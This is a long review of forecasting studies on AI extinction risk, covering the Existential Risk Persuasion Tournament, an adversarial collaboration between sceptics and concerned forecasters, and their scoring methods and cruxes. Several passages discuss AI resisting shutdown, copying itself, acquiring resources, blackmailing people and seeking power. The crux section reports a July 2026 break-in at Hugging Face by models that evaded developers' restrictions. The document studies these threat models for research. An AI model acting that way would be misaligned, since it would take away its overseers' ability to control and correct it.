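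Her model for the second kind is a financial crisis. Decades of deregulation let banks hold less cash in reserve, and for a long time nothing went wrong, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Past a certain point, a shock the system could once have absorbed was enough to break it. If AI weakens economies, politics and armies in this way, a technical plateau doesn't guarantee safety, because systems no more capable than those at the plateau could still do the damage by being everywhere. The first slice of cheese would hold and people would still be in danger, which the multiplication doesn't allow for.

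Vredenburgh also doubts that an accident would reliably prompt a ban, the route to a cultural plateau that Cappelen and his coauthors consider most promising, because a system that absorbs every small shock until it collapses gives no useful warning. Careful reflection may not produce a ban either. Under the precautionary principle, governments should avoid policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. But each new AI system adds only a little risk, so a government that judges them one at a time will approve them all, even if it would have rejected them as a package. She also thinks that a regulator who deliberately left safety rules weak, hoping for an accident bad enough to win support for a ban, would be using the victims as a means to an end.

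Cappelen and colleagues answered the structural point with their definition of a technical plateau. If weak AI systems could drive humanity to extinction over several centuries, then those systems were powerful enough to threaten survival, and the world never reached a plateau. This keeps the multiplication valid but makes the first number harder to estimate. A participant who expects progress in AI to stall must also judge whether existing AI would be safe if it were used everywhere for thousands of years.

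## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists worked on the same teams and could win money for changing each other's minds, whereas the superforecasters who scored Carlsmith's premises argued mostly among themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute organised the tournament. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research identified the first superforecasters.

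The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Karger's team chose the experts from volunteers, so they weren't a random sample of any profession. According to figures quoted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common among effective altruists. Self-selection also affected the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that three had declined to join because they thought the experts were wrong and didn't expect to enjoy the exercise.

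Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise them. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote down their reasons throughout, producing more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

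### Rewarding accuracy about 2100

For questions with answers due by 2024 or 2030, the institute set money aside and promised bonuses under a proper scoring rule, one that gives forecasters their best expected result when they report what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes an event has probability q but reports r can expect this penalty:

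q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²

The expected penalty has slope 2(r − q) with respect to r, so it is smallest when r equals q, and giving a higher or lower answer loses money on average.

Such rules don't help with forecasts of extinction by 2100. Nobody could collect a bonus if it happened, and if it didn't, the outcome would barely distinguish a forecaster who said 3% from one who said 0.38%. The first gave survival a 97% chance and the second 99.62%, so survival would favour the second by a factor of only 1.03.

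The institute instead used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what other superforecasters and experts will say, and earn more for predicting it well. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. People who had to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people scored on the real outcome, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. This doesn't show that the method works over eighty years. In any case, the tournament's headline figures are mainly the participants' own beliefs, which they gave alongside these predictions and were not paid to get right.

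### The medians

Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. A future in which AI permanently took power but left most people alive, which Carlsmith would count, was neither. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
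| Extinction from AI: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from AI: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from AI: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only eight times for 2100. Dividing each group's extinction estimate for 2100 by its catastrophe estimate suggests that the experts thought about a quarter of AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, and the superforecasters about 18%. On the logarithmic scale used for Carlsmith's reviewers, disagreement about the chance of catastrophe accounts for about five-sixths of the 2100 gap, and disagreement about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction accounts for the rest. This split is rough, because a ratio of medians is not any one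 person's belief, and an extinction spread over decades might not meet the definition of catastrophe.

Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there are records, at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't gloomier about everything. But participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Karger thinks they may share a belief that the world is fragile. They could also think that AI will make the other dangers worse.

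The forecasts varied very widely around the medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that between 3% and 6% of the forecasts, depending on the question, were exactly zero, and that most of these came from superforecasters. Even without the zeros, a forecast near the top of the range was thousands of times higher than one near the bottom.

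### Four months of argument

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight even on this narrowing. The usual test of significance treats the forecasts as independent, which they weren't, and people may have changed their forecasts because of news about AI during those months. 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the dropouts could account for part of any change in a median. Karger says those who stayed mostly kept their views.

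Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, point out that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their beliefs on new evidence by the rules of probability. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, especially on questions about a future so distant that they would never be shown to be wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

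Some participants blamed the format. One described teammates as "mostly anonymous usernames" and recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that 59 questions had spread the discussion too thin. In his account, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he changed one teammate's thinking by identifying a specific doubt, which was whether an AI could understand causality. He pointed the teammate to Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causality. McCluskey suspected that the teammate had other objections but never got around to describing them.

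Karger watched an expert cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, and a superforecaster reply that these were only one philosopher's opinion. Neither made progress, because the expert offered a conclusion when the superforecaster wanted the reasons for it. The organisers went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still didn't want to change their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a smaller study with 22 people to find out whether closer engagement would help.

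### What the two sides wrote

The teams' summaries, which Hadshar condenses, cover all five steps of the basic argument. On capability, the sceptics pointed to decades of failed predictions about AI and doubted that making models larger would keep making them better. The worried side replied that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected.

The tournament's participants spent more effort than Carlsmith's reviewers on how an AI could kill everyone. The sceptics argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the great effort of hunting them down. People would also defend themselves, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. The worried participants named engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. They also argued that extinction could be a side effect.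 An AI might use up resources that people need or cool the planet for its own purposes, or several AIs might fight each other with humans caught between them. An AI could do any of these without caring whether a remote village survives, so the sceptics' point about the effort of hunting people down doesn't answer these scenarios.

Some sceptics wrote that AI would have no ill intent, and others that it might look for resources in space. Their opponents replied that an AI could act first to prevent people from shutting it down. The sceptics also trusted the growing field of safety research, with help from AI systems, to solve alignment. Their opponents thought safety was falling behind and that people might get only a few attempts at alignment.

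The last disagreement was about whether people would hand over control to AI. Sceptics thought that governments and companies would see the danger of putting AI in charge of critical systems, and that regulation would work. The worried side expected institutions to hand over control anyway because it would be more efficient. Both sides were predicting how institutions would behave, so no result in computer science would settle the disagreement.

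### Whether timelines explain the gap

Both groups expected advanced AI well before the end of the century. The median expert predicted that a system would first meet a long list of abilities in 2046, and the median superforecaster predicted 2060. They expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038 and 2050, respectively.

These differences are too small to explain the gap in risk on their own. Arrival in 2046 leaves 54 years until 2100, compared with 40 for arrival in 2060. If both groups expected the same small yearly risk after arrival, the experts' total would be about a third higher than the superforecasters', but it was eight times as high.

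Karger's team also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, regardless of label. The two groups gave similar answers to most of the 45 shorter-run questions. Because they mostly expect similar things over the next few years, events in those years will do little to show which group is right about 2100.

A better test is to assume that the technology has arrived and see whether the gap closes. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to do this for two thresholds. AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Transformative AI meant a year in which the world economy grew more than 15% beyond its previous peak. These are the medians of those who answered:

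| Probability of extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2100, from AI, no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 removes only about a fifth of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' risk estimates for 2100 on a logarithmic scale, and it widens the gap in percentage points. Assuming transformative AI removes about half of the gap. The experts gave a 25% chance that economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The superforecasters may therefore have been more doubtful that capable AI would transform the economy quickly than that it would exist. McCluskey guessed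 that about half of the disagreement he encountered came from different views of how powerful AI would be this century.

Only 21 to 23 experts gave these answers, so a few people could move the medians. The conditional questions, as Hadshar quotes them, also refer to "human extinction" without specifying that AI must cause it. The median superforecaster already put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, so the apparent rise to 1% may partly reflect the broader question.

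Although the two groups disagreed about the risk, both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different dangers. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only after the tournament, when they were dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

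The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates online. Their median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then asked the same group to give their estimates in the form "1 in X", after showing them a list of events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million. This was lower than the earlier estimate of 2% by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had told the respondents anything new about AI.

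The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. When they removed the rarest examples from the list in a further test, some people chose the lowest odds still on it. Those people may have meant "as unlikely as anything you've shown me" rather than those specific odds. Someone asked for a percentage may use 1% or 2% in the same way. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the probability at about 15%.

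Examples can also improve an estimate. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the odds for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Estimates of AI risk can't be checked against death records the way sting estimates can, so the experiment can't establish whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is the better answer.

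A median of 2% in any survey about extinction therefore depends partly on the form people filled in. The tournament's main results compare groups who used the same form, which is safer, but only if the form affects both groups about equally. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected specialists and superforecasters to be less affected by the form than the public. A reader replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would transform their estimates. By September 2024, the institute hadn't tested for the effect in either group.

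Researchers could randomly split a sample in half and question each half in a different format. They could also ask about rare events of known frequency to find out who can estimate small probabilities, and Karger's colleagues have begun experiments of this kind. The difficulty of estimating small probabilities is also a reason to split the argument into separate premises, as Carlsmith did. Most of his reviewers' answers on single premises lay between 10% and 95%, a range in which people have far more practice.

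### The forecasts that came due

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. One was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

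Both groups also underestimated how well AI would do on three written tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and the comprehension of long texts. On average across these tests and the Olympiad, the experts had given the actual results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their low forecasts for AI didn't come from general caution about technology.

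The experts did better on AI progress. But much of the surprise came from one advance, in large language models, so the four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports.

Participants' accuracy on short-run questions also had almost no correlation with how high they rated the long-term risks. Karger had expected something like this in 2024, because worried and unworried participants had made very similar short-run forecasts. The questions were a poor test of whether someone could foresee upheaval. Many concerned slow trends or rare events that didn't happen, so individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. A person could score well by expecting little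 change, and a good score is therefore weak evidence of how they would judge a technology that might cause upheaval.

The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Meanwhile, the institute has turned to repeatedly surveying a panel of experts about AI.

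## The adversarial collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters

Karger and colleagues found that four months of argument in the tournament hardly changed either side's views, and some participants blamed the format. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, one main question and regular video calls. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues consider four possible explanations for the disagreement: the two sides had not engaged with each other enough, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they differed over something more basic than AI.

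### Eleven people on each side

All eleven sceptics had taken part in the tournament, where they put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and impressed the organisers or their teammates with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The organisers also sought eleven concerned participants who would put the risk above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Two of the people they chose gave lower estimates, of 9% and 4%.

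The collaboration defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive but powerless would not count, though it would under Carlsmith's definition. This exclusion affected the forecast of at least one concerned participant, who went from 65% to 55% partly by giving more weight to takeovers that people survive.

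The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading about AI risk and three question-and-answer sessions with people who work on it. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers together came up with about 250 cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising ones into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four questions for forecasts of about an hour.

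Over the course of the project, the sceptics' median forecast of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six gave a reason from outside the project, which was that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered theirs. One sceptic told a colleague on a call that events in the next seven years might well change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that someone who expects to raise a forecast should raise it already, and multiplied theirs by ten.

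The two sides also disagreed widely about a smaller disaster, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned. Their disagreement therefore went beyond whether a few survivors could hold out in remote places, which had taken up much of the tournament's discussion.

### Whether they understood each other

Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that the superforecasters never properly took in the arguments for concern. Others thought the experts spent too much time among people who agreed with them. If either group was right, two months of close engagement should have brought the forecasts together, but it mostly didn't.

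The organisers also checked whether participants understood the views they disagreed with. In a closing survey, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar answers. Both wrote that sceptics think extinction would take many steps, killing everyone is hard, the case for worry is mostly theoretical, and people will probably manage to control AI. Both wrote that the concerned side thinks progress is fast, alignment is technically difficult, and competition makes developers careless.

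The lists didn't match completely. As Rosenberg and colleagues group the answers, the concerned participants left out two of the sceptics' own arguments, that 2100 is too soon and that nobody has shown that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people. The researchers later name both subjects among the main sources of the disagreement. The sceptics left out the first argument on the concerned side's own list, that survival requires many things to go right, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed. Because there was room for only three arguments, people may have left one out because they found it weak.

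Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but some on both sides still thought the other had misunderstood them. The researchers call their evidence against this first explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, because summarising an argument is a rather easy test of understanding and the concerned side put in less than half as much time as the sceptics.

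### Measuring what an answer would change

The second explanation was that the two sides disagree about 2100 because they expect different things by 2030. If so, telling both what will have happened by 2030 should bring their forecasts together.

Write U for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and C for a possible crux. Participants gave P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), from which the researchers calculated the remaining probability:

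P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C))

Out of 647 sets of answers, they dropped six that were mathematically impossible and seven that implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which they took for mistakes.

They then needed a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. They chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a yes-or-no question is:

D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

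Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. D(p‖q) is then how much higher their score would be, on average, if they reported p instead of q and p is right. The study's figures use base-10 logarithms.

Value of information measures how much the answer to a question is expected to change one person's forecast:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C)‖P(U))

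In an example from the study, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and her risk estimate would rise to 28% if it did. The first formula gives 15.7% if it doesn't. D(28%‖20%) is 0.00797 and D(15.7%‖20%) is 0.00266, so:

VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.0045

That number is hard to interpret without a maximum to compare it with. If Alice could be told whether the catastrophe will happen, the value of information would be 0.217, so her question provides about 2% of the maximum. This comparison is especially useful for the sceptics, because people who are already almost certain have little left to learn from any question.

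Value of discrimination measures how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The gap between forecasts a and b is D(a‖b) + D(b‖a), and:

VOD = gap now − (P(C) × gap if C happens + P(not C) × gap if it doesn't)

The two people usually disagree about P(C), so the researchers combine their estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A negative result means that the two are expected to disagree more after learning whether C is true.

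In a hypothetical case that would strongly support the second explanation, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't. They differ because one gives that growth a 1% chance and the other gives it 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove, in expectation, about 99% of the gap between their risk estimates. No question in the study came anywhere near that for the typical pair.

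### The best question the participants found

The strongest convergent crux was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when running in the wild. The evaluator could be ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. One of the two versions of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, while the next best question came first for seven.

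The study's figure for how much this crux would help comes from a pair with the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if the evaluator finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

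Their combined probability for the finding is 22%. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between them is 0.493 now and is expected to fall by 5.35%, to 0.466, once they know the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and report that resolving the crux would close about 1.2 points. Averaging the differences in the table directly gives about 1.0, so more than 21 points remain by either method.

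Nearly all of the change would be in Yael's view, and the two would come closer only if the evaluator found nothing. An alarming result would widen the gap, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more worried at all. A question can therefore be a convergent crux in this sense even if its answer would not move both people toward each other.

A question can be expected to bring two people together only if they already disagree about its answer. This is because a person's forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts they would hold under each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If Blake and Yael had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap between them could not have shrunk, in percentage points or on the logarithmic scale. It shrinks because Blake thinks the alarming result less likely than Yael does, so the combined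 figure gives more weight than she would to the result that reassures her. In the tournament, the most and least worried participants had made similar forecasts for most short-run questions, so those questions had little chance of closing the gap.

Even people on the same side read the evaluator's finding differently. Kim, a sceptic, would have gone from 0.02% to 5%, reasoning that an AI that spreads like a virus needs only one mistake to get loose. Another sceptic, James, thought a model might pass "only barely", and that the news would push people to improve their safeguards. Among the concerned participants, Ume would have dropped from 60% to 3%, arguing that a model powerful enough to pass, and willing to let people watch it do so, would most likely be aligned. Two others thought the testing itself was good news, because it would mean evaluators could catch such behaviour.

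### What would change each side's mind

The table gives group medians for the evaluator question and some of the other leading questions. The baselines are 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics. The last two columns show value of information as a share of the most a person could learn.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics | Value: concerned | Value: sceptics |
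| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts accept a solution in principle to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluator finds that models can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
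| Median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% | 0% | 0.45% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% | 0.09% | 0.03% |

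Apart from the evaluator's finding, different evidence would have changed each group's forecasts. The concerned participants looked for whether anyone was making progress on alignment, while the sceptics looked for technology that could kill everyone or an AI actually grabbing power. A proof that alignment could be solved would have cut the median concerned forecast from 25% to 2% but left the median sceptic's unchanged, because the sceptics regarded the problem as theoretical.

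Each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The study's researchers think participants assumed that if people whose reasoning they trust had changed their minds by 2030, something must have happened to justify it, rather than simply deferring to them. The median sceptic didn't extend that trust to alignment researchers, which made the question about them the most divisive in the study. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would have lowered that to 15% if alignment researchers halved their estimates and raised it to 33.8% if they didn't. The sceptic paired with Riley to represent this question would not have moved either way. Both thought alignment researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the expected gap between the two grew by about 10%.

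Six questions had no value to the median person on either side. They included whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year to 2030, whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, and whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence. The last question failed because of its wording. Participants on both sides thought instrumental convergence was important, but Ume said such examples would not be hard to produce, and others objected that the result would depend on who was judging.

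A mathematical breakthrough by AI would not have changed the forecasts much either. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant a 10% chance, that by 2030 an AI system would solve the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it did not, while the concerned group's was 20% and 23.75% respectively.

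Some individual effects were larger than these medians. The median value of each participant's own best question was 5% of the possible maximum for the concerned group and nearly 10% for the sceptics.

### The questions that events have reached

Most of the questions have a deadline of 2030, but events could settle some of them sooner. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 bears on two of them. The evaluator question requires a project like METR to conclude that models have all three abilities, and the break-in alone doesn't show that models can copy themselves or survive an attempt at shutdown. The question about developers disabling a power-seeking AI has a lower threshold. The qualifying behaviour includes hacking and getting around developers' attempts to restrict the system, so the July incident appears to meet that condition. The developers must also have tried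 afterwards to disable or destroy the system, and it must have cost at least $10 million.

Several of the most valuable questions can't be answered before 2030, because they depend on what superforecasters or alignment researchers will say then.

### The next thousand years

If the third explanation were right, the two sides would expect similar technology for a while and then very different consequences. The forecasts fit this well. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group but 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

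To explain those four centuries, the sceptics pointed to the difficult tasks that machines still can't do, as with self-driving cars. They expected robots to lag well behind software, and they gave a 20% chance that people will build powerful AI and then not deploy it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned participants. The concerned participants replied that AI would speed up the research that improves it, and that it wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

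At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of severe harms over a thousand years. Besides extinction, it included AI halving the human population, and AI, or people misusing it, driving wellbeing in the median country below 4 on a ten-point scale. (The median country scored 5.7 in 2020–2022.)

| When one of these harms first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
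| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the study's often-quoted totals of 40% and 30%. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, because medians of separate answers needn't sum to the total. The two groups differ by a factor of nearly five about this century but hardly disagree about the millennium. Many sceptics didn't think of themselves as relaxed about AI, and one said a 1% risk was high.

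The two groups agree less than their totals suggest, because they had different harms in mind. The sceptics' medians for the separate harms before 2100 add up to about 7.6%. Extinction accounts for 0.06 percentage points of that, and low wellbeing for most of the rest. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, about two-thirds of which is extinction. The concerned group's median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with 0.02% for the sceptics. The survey didn't break down the later centuries this way, so it is unclear whether the sceptics' extra probability after 2100 is for extinction or for a long period of low wellbeing. The longer time frame and the broader definition of harm each account for some of the convergence.

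The two groups also disagreed about what goals an AI would have, regardless of when advanced AI arrives. The sceptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which would require killing everybody. They added that violence takes effort, and Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. They also thought an AI trained on human data might pick up human values. The concerned participants thought that an AI pursuing almost any large goal might seek the resources people live on, and that training a system to behave well in familiar situations wouldn't guarantee its goals in new ones.

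One longer-range question was whether the world economy would grow more than 15% beyond its previous peak in some year by 2070. The concerned group put the probability at 15% to 75%, and the sceptics at 0.1% to 11.2%. The question was more informative for the concerned participants than any question about 2030. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four saw no connection. Vincent, who was concerned, would have put the risk at 60% if such growth occurred, because an AI able to transform the economy would also be powerful enough to do enormous harm. Stella, also in the concerned group, would have put it at 1%. The question excluded production by AI outside human control, so she took growth on that scale to mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

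### Different starting points

The fourth explanation is the hardest to test. It would gain support if people kept disagreeing about the risk after agreeing about the technology, and if their reasons depended on how to judge unusual claims in general. Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of both, but they relied on reading participants' comments and did not measure general outlooks separately.

Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was that humanity would die out within a few decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while for the concerned participants, it was that people could continue to live safely alongside something cleverer than themselves, given that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Teshi, a concerned participant,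 said that sceptics assume "default-success" and list what must go wrong, while worried people assume "default-failure" and list what must go right. Soares had made the same point against Carlsmith's premises.

The researchers also describe the concerned participants as more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary challenged this. One said it was a difference in worldview only if the concerned participants reasoned the same way about other subjects, and that it might be special pleading if they did so only about AI. Another thought the debate itself produced the contrast, because people who expect a break with the past need an argument with several steps to explain why, while those who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the record.

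A third reader accepted that account but didn't think it helped the concerned side, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The case had not persuaded a group of people chosen partly for their forecasting records, and this reader took that as a strong warning. The reader added that people who work on AI safety have more at stake, since they are among the most important people in history if they are right.

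The researchers suggest repeating the exercise on a different subject to help decide between these interpretations. If the same people split the same way over, say, the long-run effects of a new energy technology, a general difference in outlook would become a much better explanation.

### How much weight 22 people can bear

The organisers picked participants from the two ends of the range of risk estimates, so the study provides little evidence about people who put the risk at 3% or 5%, or about whether some event by 2030 would change their minds. The selection also mixed differences in opinion with differences in background. Nearly all the sceptics were professional-grade generalist forecasters, while all the concerned participants were specialists, mostly found through one funder and its contacts in effective altruism. A group of sceptical machine-learning researchers might have named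 quite different cruxes.

To check how much the rankings depended on who took part, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of eleven from each group, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The rankings of the concerned group's top few questions were fairly stable. The sceptics' best question beat each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of most questions below the top few was largely due to chance.

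The conditional forecasts were shaky. One question was about two AI disasters within three years of each other, the first causing at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage and the second at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion. The concerned group's median forecast for the risk of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The 17% median is lower than their forecast with no disasters. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

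People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. The concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies wouldn't change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because politicians and the public had started to take notice. Participants also considered the events one at a time. An evaluator's warning, an AI that writes better AI without permission and a developer's attempt to disable its own model could easily happen together, but the organisers never asked how that would change anyone's forecast.

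## Conditional trees: interviews that turn disagreements into near-term questions

In the adversarial collaboration, a typical pair of forecasters expected to disagree almost as much after learning the answer to the best question about 2030. Perhaps nobody had thought of the right question. The Forecasting Research Institute had meanwhile been looking for one more systematically. Between May 2022 and October 2023, its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, one at a time, and asked each to name events that would change their estimate of the risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its results.

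A conditional tree is a diagram in which each fork is an event that may or may not happen. The end of each branch shows how likely the final outcome would be if events went that way.

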